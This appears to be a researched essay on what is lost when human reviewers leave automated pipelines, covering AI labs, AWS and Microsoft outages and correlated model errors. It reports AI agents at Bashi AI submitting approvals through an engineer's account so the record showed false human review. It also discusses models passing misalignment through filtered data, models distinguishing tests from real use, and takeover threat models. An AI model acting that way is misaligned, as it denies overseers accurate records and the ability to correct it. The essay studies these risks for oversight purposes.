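A real human decision can also get lost. The first engineer approved two changes on the condition that a wrong figure, which would otherwise have passed as valid, was fixed first. The engineer wrote this condition in a comment, which the system did not act on. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer had the authority to stop the merge and could have done so by requesting changes instead of approving.

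### An absent reviewer or one who exists only on the record

A false approval is dangerous because of how other people respond to the record. For any single change, it is no worse than no approval, since neither catches a fault. StrongDM's engineers knew that nobody would read the code, so they had a strong reason to build scenarios and copies of other services. Someone reading Bashi AI's records would conclude that the technical lead had approved the change and see less need for other checks. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product.

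A company that openly replaces a reviewer can measure what the replacement does. In an optional mode of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model handles requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the model approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the model reviewed 720 and denied seven, three of which went to the user. Bashi AI could not have produced such figures for its own approvals, because it had no record of which decisions were Manji's.

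Having a reviewer on the record has some value, because that person may sometimes actually review the changes. As an illustration with invented fractions, if Manji seriously considered half of the changes his account approved and caught a quarter of the faults in those, he would have stopped one fault in eight, compared with none if there were no reviewer. Bashi AI's customers also have analysts who check the software's reports before lending, though an analyst would not notice a fault that leaked a borrower's documents.

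StrongDM's customers could read that no human reviewed the code, but this disclosure was less useful because they had no accepted way to judge whether the substitutes for human review were good enough. A fault in access-control software could expose every system it protects, so StrongDM's experiment may have put more at stake than Bashi AI's approvals did.

For the same software with the same tests, however, a reviewer who exists only on the record is probably a greater risk than one who is openly missing. When people know there is no reviewer, engineers, customers and auditors can demand a substitute, but a false record of review leads them to think they don't need one. The error can also last for years, because every new approval makes the control look more reliable.

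Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. Requiring a tap on a physical key, such as Yubico's, would also show that a person had approved a change, but not that the person had read it. Someone in a hurry could tap the key 86 times without reading anything. Three days after the period Manji studied, Bashi AI's agents were still using his account. He planned to give them separate accounts before the audit and to tell the auditor that agents had submitted some of the approvals.

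## AI laboratories: automated work on the next AI system

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use their AI models to write much of the code for the next ones, and increasingly to run experiments and review changes. As at Bashi AI, agents produce far more work than staff can read closely. But at these laboratories the product is an AI model, which may later write and review code for its successor.

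### How much the models write

When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The number of changes merged then grew even faster than Claude's share had, from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September, according to Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026). The September figure seems to be a peak, since the company's chart shows about 17,000 a day early that month and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

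The same chart has a "quiet week" at the end of July, when merges fell from 6,000–8,000 per weekday to under 1,000. The label doesn't include a reason. If staff were on holiday, the drop suggests that people were still starting most of the work, even if Claude then did nearly all of it.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't measure how many changes had a human checkpoint, because an engineer who types "make the data loader faster" has steered a change even if she never opens the file. The other 12% may also have had a human reviewer, since The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that Google's developers review the code its AI generates.

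### How many reviewers 30,000 changes would need

Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each, which is short for anything but a simple change, would take 5,000 hours. That is a full eight-hour day for 625 people, or half a day for 1,250 people who spend the other half on their own work.

| What people read | Hours a day | Reviewers at 8 hours each | Reviewers at 4 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 changes (May) | 417 | 52 | 104 |
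| All 30,000 changes (September) | 5,000 | 625 | 1,250 |
| One in 20 of the 30,000 | 250 | 31 | 63 |
| A random 100 of the 30,000 | 17 | 2 | 4 |

A wealthy company could hire 1,250 reviewers, but it would need 2,500 when the volume next doubled. The chart shows merges growing roughly fourfold between mid-July and the September peak. The company would also lose much of the speed it uses the agents for.

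Reading a small random sample takes little effort but finds rare faults slowly. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, 30 harmful changes merge each day, and a daily sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including one. On average, more than ten days would pass and more than 300 harmful changes would merge before one appeared in the sample, and reviewers would still have to recognise it.

### Which changes still need a person

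In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar explain that the parts of Claude Code that Anthropic considers critical have a code owner, an employee who must approve every change to them. These include the product's core and its system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of each session. But Claude alone reviews many changes to the "outer layers".

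Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, also wants lawyers involved in questions of legal risk, and specialists involved in security-sensitive code and trust boundaries. Trust boundaries are the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system with different permissions. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), she warns that the balance will keep changing as models improve. Anthropic gives customers similar advice in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, which reserves human review for regulated and critical code but has a person decide whether to build each specification.

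The Claude Code team reached this arrangement over more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then compared Claude's reviews with the problems found in particular files, and stopped requiring a human where Claude had caught all of them. When a change later causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases and adjusts the reviewer to catch it. A new model must do better than the old one on these tests before replacing it.

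This is a careful way to remove a reviewer, and much of it resembles the planted errors that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. But the collection can contain only problems somebody noticed, so a fault that both the human reviewers and Claude missed never counted against Claude. A perfect record can also reflect a small sample, as with Customer.io's first 500 AI-approved changes.

Wu and Shihipar were describing a product that customers install, and the rules for the code that trains Claude may be stricter. But Anthropic's engineers also use Claude Code to build later models, so its outer layers are part of that work.

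### Running the experiments

Choosing and running experiments has been harder to automate than writing code. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measured how OpenAI's researchers use agents. Without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They did best at checking on training runs and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model to produce answers). Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, but OpenAI described humans as still central to the work.

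*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent something new. The agents were given a problem from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Researchers had addressed that problem by developing a technique for a model to learn from its own mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique did. The test used only one technique, and agents may do better on others.

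Partial automation can still speed up a laboratory considerably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

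Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Both statements could be true if AI helped greatly with some steps while others still limited the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu also said that humans would keep oversight, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

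### When the product reviews its successor

At an AI laboratory, a fault in one model can weaken the check on the next model, whereas a faulty trading program loses money but doesn't alter the limits meant to stop it.

Suppose an agent tidies the program that removes poor examples from the training data. The new version also drops very short answers, many of which are some form of "I don't know". Every test passes and the training run finishes normally, but the resulting model guesses a little more often when it is unsure. The laboratory then uses this model to grade training examples for its successor. The model gives confident guesses higher marks than the old grader did, so the successor learns from even more of them.

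A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when such a fault grows. Let *s* be the share of faulty examples in the first model's training data. Each generation multiplies the share by *g* if nobody intervenes, and people remove a fraction *c* of the faulty examples before training. After *n* generations the share is

*s* × [*g*(1 − *c*)]^*n*

Suppose 5% of the examples are faulty at the start and *g* is 1.5. If people remove 40% of the faulty examples in each generation, the multiplier is 0.9 and the faulty share falls to about 3% after five generations. If they remove 20%, the multiplier is 1.2 and the share rises to 12%. With no human check, it rises to 38%. The share falls only if people remove more than a third of the faulty examples, so even a mediocre check can be enough to control the fault. Removing that check can allow the fault to grow.

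If *g* is below 1, the fault fades without human intervention. This could happen if each new model learns mostly from other data, or if automatic tests penalise the fault. The multiplier may also change from one generation to the next. Without measurements from real laboratories, the calculation can't show whether *g* is more often above or below 1.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who reads the training data carefully may still miss an inherited fault. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

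Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any answer that wasn't made up solely of numbers in the required format. The researchers then used 10,000 of the remaining answers to train a "student", a fresh copy of the model the teacher was based on. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

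The same method passed on more dangerous behaviour. Training on insecure code had made one teacher model harmful in many situations. The researchers had it generate numbers too, and also removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary, open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

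This seems to happen because teacher and student start with the same settings, or weights. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights slightly, and those shifts affect everything it produces, including lists of numbers. Training the student to imitate any of these outputs tends to shift its weights the same way. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step of training. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, because the same shift then has a different effect on each model's behavior.

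This limits the danger for a laboratory that trains each new generation from scratch. But companies often make several versions of a model from one base, and use an older version to write or grade training data for a newer one. A person who read all 10,000 lists of numbers would have found nothing wrong, so a checkpoint at that stage would need to test the trained student or track which model produced the data. A reviewer from a different model family would also help, because it would be less likely to share the fault.

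### Who outside would notice

Users get no obvious sign that a model is guessing slightly more often. Those who don't recognise a wrong answer won't complain, and those who do will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. By contrast, a claimant in Michigan knew she hadn't committed fraud, and a passenger in a stopped car knows that it isn't moving, so both can complain, even if nobody listens for months.

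Users find many faults after a model is released, but a laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time, its only users are employees and other models. If it wrongly approves certain bad changes, they harm the users of a later model, who have no reason to connect their problems with an old review.

Outside evaluators can partly fill this gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that few outsiders see. The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made important redactions, but other researchers can't check how METR reached those conclusions from the evidence.

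METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered, and Anthropic had released newer ones by then.

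### From an unread change to a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future by delegating more and more work to AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, people lose some of their bargaining power. Yet each decision to delegate looks sensible, and any company that refuses may fall behind.

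Michigan's caseworkers were reluctant to find fraud, which limited how many people the state could accuse. A laboratory with 1,250 human reviewers would similarly depend on their cooperation, and some might refuse to approve a project or might warn the public about it. If AI agents did the same work, the laboratory's leaders would have fewer people to persuade.

People in such a world would still have votes and property, which they could use to demand protection. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would be enough, because companies with AI workforces could influence politics, and governments could depend on those companies for revenue. The disagreement is largely about whether legal rights can last once the people who hold them are no longer needed. Many retired people keep their rights today without working, but their societies still depend on other people's work.

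The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a sudden loss of control as a separate possibility. In that case, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The experts disagreed about how likely this was. They judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This matters for a laboratory that replaces reviewers with test cases, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

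*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what would have to go wrong. It separates human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. For disempowerment, important authority must first pass to AI. People's real influence must then decline, and they must lose every realistic way of restoring it. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For example, an AI laboratory that stops reading most of its code has delegated a great deal, but it can still hire reviewers, return to an older model or stop training.

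The paper also describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a widening gap can still be safe if the controls began with a large margin, and that even a constant gap can be dangerous. The number of merges at Anthropic grew twelvefold from May to the September peak, almost certainly faster than its staff's capacity to read them. But this number is a poor measure of danger, because most changes may be harmless and automatic review improved over the same period.

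### Human and organisational limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think how quickly its effects arrive will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks.

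The laboratory evidence fits this last point fairly well. Agents that write most of a company's code achieved only 15% of one human invention, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace is based largely on tasks with clear answers. If progress depends on choosing which questions to study, people will probably stay involved longer than one would expect from the merge figures.

The argument that organisations adapt slowly is weaker for AI laboratories than for hospitals or courts. Anthropic's tools for storing and tracking code couldn't handle the volume, so seven people there built a new system, and the company moved to it within five months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. A laboratory can change its own procedures without waiting for a legislature or retraining a whole profession, so it could automate its research long before most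 other organisations have adapted to the results. That would leave less time for the institutional reforms and preparation for AI-related harms that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

### The November 2026 dispute

On 25 November, Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

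Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. A few days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability. The two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

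The leaders of all three companies therefore publicly support human control, and as rivals they have a reason to exaggerate their differences. Their statements concern who should have the final say over AI, but don't address how many of the day's 30,000 changes a person needs to read.

Amodei's distinction is also harder to apply to work on the next model than to driving. An agent that edits the training data is completing a task, but the edit might affect how a later model responds when people try to correct it. A laboratory could require a person's approval for such changes, as Anthropic already does for Claude Code's system prompt. If one change in 1,000 qualified, 30 a day would need approval at the September peak, and a staff of about eight could have two people spend more than an hour on each.

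## Which failures appear only when nobody can intervene

People were on duty during many of the failures in trading, benefits and driverless cars. Two questions help identify the failures that depend on the last person's absence: whether one competent person with the power to stop the system would have ended the failure, and whether it already occurs under nominal review, when somebody is on record as the reviewer but changes nothing.

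| Failure | Would one competent person have ended it? | Does it occur under nominal review? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that no automatic stop can see | Usually | Yes |
| A state that the automation cannot leave | Yes, given time | Yes, but rarely for long |
| A maker and a checker with the same blind spot | Only if she judges independently | Yes, and under real review too |
| An unforeseen case in which nobody may depart from the rule | Yes, if she has the authority | Yes |
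| People who can no longer take over | Yes, but nobody competent is left | Yes |
| A decision that nobody can answer for | No, because stopping a system explains nothing | Yes |

Unseen faults, stuck systems and unforeseen cases persist only when no one is effectively overseeing the pipeline. Usually, only stuck systems require that no one be present at all, because the other two can persist even with a nominal reviewer there. Shared blind spots, lost skills and unclear responsibility begin earlier, sometimes while capable people are still doing the work.

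### Faults no automatic stop can see

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe or made it less severe, but the driver was distracted and did neither. In Michigan, investigators as well as MiDAS let through many wrong fraud findings because both applied the same rules.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, had a smaller fault of this type during its large outage in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, its customer support site switched to another region as planned when the trouble began. The site got customers' account details from a separate program and was designed to bypass that program if a request failed. But the program returned invalid information instead of failing, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

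An employee who spoke to one of these customers would have realised that something was wrong, but the customers could not open a support case. A fault that blocks complaints also slows the later review that might have caught it.

One competent person is enough only if she sees the right things. If she watches only daily totals, she will miss a fault that leaves them unchanged, much as an automatic stop would.

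### States the automation cannot leave

The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in Amazon's northern Virginia data centres. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many Amazon customers and other Amazon services use. Before connecting to DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book.

Amazon updates these addresses automatically as machines fail or traffic grows. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy runs in a separate group of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails.

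Suppose one Enactor picks up plan 100 (the plan numbers are invented). It confirms that plan 100 is newer than the one in use and starts work but runs into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner writes many more plans, and a second Enactor quickly applies plan 120 to every address. The slow Enactor then reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 120 with plan 100, because it checked the plan's age only at the start.

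The second Enactor has now finished, so it deletes plans much older than its own. One of them is plan 100, which DynamoDB's main address has just begun to use. The deletion empties the address record, and programs can no longer find the database.

Deleting a plan in use also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying any later plan, so having three copies did not help. AWS writes that the situation "ultimately required manual operator intervention to correct".

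Engineers had the authority to intervene throughout the outage, but the fault had damaged some of the systems they needed to do so. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

Restoring the DynamoDB database exposed a second problem, this time in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2's management software keeps a "lease" on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Many leases expired during the outage, and a server without a lease can't start new virtual computers. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew all the expired leases.

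Suppose the software can renew 1,000 leases a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 100,000 servers are waiting. Working through the queue would take 100 minutes, so most attempts expire before the software reaches them and rejoin the queue. The software runs at full capacity but completes almost no renewals. These numbers are invented, but AWS describes the same pattern, which it calls congestive collapse.

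Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this failure, so its engineers carefully tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease, but delayed network updates and other knock-on problems prolonged the outage until 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

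One engineer with the right knowledge and access could probably have repaired the address record, though perhaps not everything that followed. If nobody had been able to intervene, both problems might have lasted indefinitely. In the time-to-stop model, the automatic rate *a* is zero for a system stuck this way, so the time to stop depends only on the human rate *b*.

A nominal reviewer offers more protection against a stuck system than against a hidden fault. She may approve a wrong fraud finding without reading it, but she will notice when her screen stops working. As long as she can reach someone who can repair it, the system won't stay stuck for long.

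Software could also do some of these repairs. An AI agent with enough access might have rebuilt the address record faster than the engineers did, unless it depended on DynamoDB, as some of the engineers' tools seem to have done. Amazon chose to switch off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault and added protection against wrong plans.

### Makers and checkers with the same blind spot

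A company that removes a human reviewer often replaces them with a second automatic check. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of faults, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1) when their misses are independent, but still 10% when they miss exactly the same faults.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. Ghanem shows that the share of faults that escape is the product of the two separate rates plus their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. For two checks that each miss a share *m* of faults, with a correlation *r* between their misses, this becomes

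share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses (*r*) | Faults that both checks miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

Language models seem to belong near the bottom of the table. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations measure errors in estimated probabilities, so they are only a rough guide to how often two code reviewers would miss the same fault. The human range also comes from earlier research, and some of the gap may reflect harder or more surprising questions.

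Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones tended to make more similar errors. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct connection between them. A laboratory that buys its checking model from another supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects.

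Asking more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

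Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) report a more encouraging result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program, but had coding agents write 48 versions from the same specification. They ran these versions on a million random inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average. When three versions voted, the average fell to 131.

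If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Shared errors removed most of this theoretical benefit, but voting still prevented two thirds of the failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially difficult. A person might do more good by clarifying those parts beforehand than by reading all 48 programs afterwards.

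Shared errors can also make a checker look better than it is. Suppose somebody plants 100 faults in a code base and an AI reviewer misses ten. If the same reviewer misses 40 out of 100 faults made by the coding agent it normally checks, its real miss rate is four times the rate measured in the test. Ghanem proposes using this ratio to measure independence. A value of one means that the reviewer is no worse at catching that agent's faults than faults from other sources. Planted faults are still useful, but they should resemble the ones the coding agent actually makes.

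One competent person can catch an error the machines share if she makes different mistakes from theirs and forms her view before seeing their answers. But shared errors start going uncaught long before she leaves. Knight and Leveson's human programmers also failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. At Bashi AI, agents reviewed other agents' code while the records named a person as the reviewer.

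### Cases in which nobody may depart from the rule

Another part of the AWS outage involved a rule that usually works well. Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, regularly test each machine and stop sending traffic to any that fails. On the morning of 20 October, EC2 was bringing new machines into service before their network connections were ready, so healthy machines failed the test, passed it later and then failed again.

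These changing results overloaded the testing system and delayed its checks, which caused some load balancers to automatically stop using whole groups of data centres. The remaining machines could not always carry the traffic. Amazon's monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, and the healthy machines returned to service. The engineers switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., soon after EC2 recovered.

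The engineers disabled a safety measure to make the service work, which would have been a bad idea on an ordinary day. The rule had no exception for tests that were wrong. A person who knows what the rule is for can recognise such a case. A driver would have done so in the Cruise crash, when the software pulled over with a woman under the car.

Amazon has since decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove at a time, so the automation may handle a similar incident without human help. Designers can add an exception for any case they have seen, so people are needed most the first time a problem occurs.

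The employee handling a file must also have permission to depart from a rule that doesn't fit the case. Without that permission, an organisation loses the protection of human review even if it keeps its whole staff. Michigan's examiners had no such permission, so the agency had lost this protection even where an employee handled the file.

Letting someone make exceptions has drawbacks. The underwriters at the car-loan company used their discretion partly to win commissions. A narrower power, such as holding a case for a second opinion, would prevent some bad exceptions while still allowing time to notice an unusual case. AI agents may also be able to use such a power if their designers explain the purpose of a rule along with its text. The agents would need to reliably tell a real exception from a clever excuse for breaking the rule.

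### People who can no longer take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose skills they don't use. Someone who once ran a chemical plant by hand but has since spent years watching a computer run it may be close to a beginner when she has to take over. She also needs more skill than before, because she usually takes over when the computer has met something unusual.

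Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of supervisors hides the problem, because they learned the work by doing it. Their successors may never have that chance. She recommended regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. She noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators seldom intervene.

A study of colonoscopies gives some evidence that skill can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After that, the doctors used AI for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

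Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. If the patients were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every 100.

The study did not assign patients at random, and other things changed at the same time. The sample contained 795 examinations from the first three months and 1,382 from the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. If AI helps doctors see more, as earlier trials suggest, part of the decline probably came from a change in patients or workload. The result is a reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but three months of data can't show how much skill they lost.

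People can start to lose the skill to intervene as soon as they stop practising, well before their job is removed. A competent person could still take over, but the organisation may no longer employ one. Removing the job makes the skill harder to recover, because new employees have nowhere to learn it.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes that companies count such losses before they automate a job. Its method, developed at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, scores a job for the knowledge that would disappear, the company's ability to recover from failures, regulatory risk and public trust. It also warns when a company automates at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless a regulation requires a person at some step.

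That exception is risky. In Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' example, a lender automates four of the five steps in making a loan and keeps a legally required person in underwriting, so the warning disappears. If the underwriter only confirms the computer's answers, she satisfies the regulation while her skill declines. Experts also set the weights in the scoring method by judgement, and nobody has yet shown that the scores predict which companies will struggle to recover.

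A company could check this directly by switching off the automation for an afternoon and timing how long its staff take to do the work. This is practical for loan applications, but the company would need a simulator to test trading systems that handle thousands of orders a second.

### Decisions nobody can answer for

To answer for a decision, someone must be able to explain it and accept the consequences if it was wrong. Stopping the system doesn't ensure that anyone can do this. If an engineer halts a lender's software at noon, the people it refused that morning still need an explanation.

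This problem often exists even when people are involved. The German bank that refused OQ a loan had staff, but SCHUFA kept the details of her score secret. At Bashi AI, the technical lead's name was on 71 approvals, but he could not establish which decisions he had made.

Ghanem argues that current governance rules do not let organisations hand accountability to a machine. A fully automated process can still have an accountable person, such as an executive who accepts responsibility before the system starts. She need not see each decision, but she must be able to change the system or switch it off, or her sign-off means no more than a nominal review.

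### The outages of November 2026

Two large outages in November 2026 show that long failures can happen even when people are available to intervene. Microsoft's office services failed on 12 November, and a network fault stopped air traffic across the United States the next day. Both organisations had many people working on the problem. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either outage to AI, and Microsoft has ruled out AI agents as the cause of its own.

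The Microsoft fault came from a July update to servers that connect users to its services. The update passed its tests, but these focused on machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The fault did no harm for more than three months.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) identifies three conditions that triggered it. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams chat service to the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Without the fault, the servers should have handled all three at once.

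When a server stopped responding, software automatically sent its traffic to healthy ones. This is normally the right response, but every healthy server had the same fault, and the extra traffic triggered it there too. With 14% of the servers out of service, each of the others would have to carry about 16% more traffic, and with 80% out, five times its usual load. Constantin reports that more than 80% were unresponsive at the lowest point, within two hours of the start.

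As at Amazon, the automation could not get out of this state. Restarted servers immediately received all the waiting traffic and failed again. Microsoft could not quickly reverse the faulty update in its usual way either, because the update was months old. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) describes how engineers wrote a new update, took groups of servers offline to install it, and gradually returned them to service. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's summary of the final report, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

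The air traffic outage began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. Connections became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that old equipment was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. The backup communications helped little because, as Roda points out, they ran on the same network.

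Early findings pointed to two places, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. The network became stable when the contractor blocked both sites. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., after 4 hours and 45 minutes. By the FAA's count, airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop.

In *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA explains that it stopped flights "out of an abundance of caution". It did so before anyone had found the cause. Knight Capital's staff had failed to stop their router before they knew what was wrong with it. The ground stop was expensive, but it kept more aircraft from taking off while controllers' network was unreliable.

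Responsibility for the outage was unclear even though many people were involved. L3Harris (2026), the contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper cable to fibre. Earlier in November, the router's manufacturer had said its device worked as the installer had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the contractor for finding the problem too slowly. According to Hanson, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, took full responsibility. The agency so had someone to answer for the outage, although nothing suggests he had personally approved the router.

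A different group of outages the following week did have a connection with AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked failures at the National Security Agency and several large banks to badly installed security patches. AI models were finding weaknesses so quickly that staff had to install many patches without fully testing them all.

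People still approved these patches. But Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation and not the systems the patch will affect. If he is right, the approver doesn't have enough information to make the decision. Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws that AI had exposed and hired another 1,000 contractors, so a shortage of staff was probably not the only problem. More employees can install more patches, but they still need to know what each patch might break.

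### The cases compared

How long a failure lasted depended more on how noticeable it was than on how many people were present. Customers noticed the Amazon and Microsoft outages almost at once, and engineers ended both within a day. Michigan and Australia had staff throughout, but the faults in their systems lasted for years because a wrong debt notice looks much like a correct one to everyone except the person who receives it. In a car, even an obvious fault can do permanent harm before anyone elsewhere can respond.

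| Case | Who remained | What stopped the fault | How long it took | Could anyone undo the harm? |
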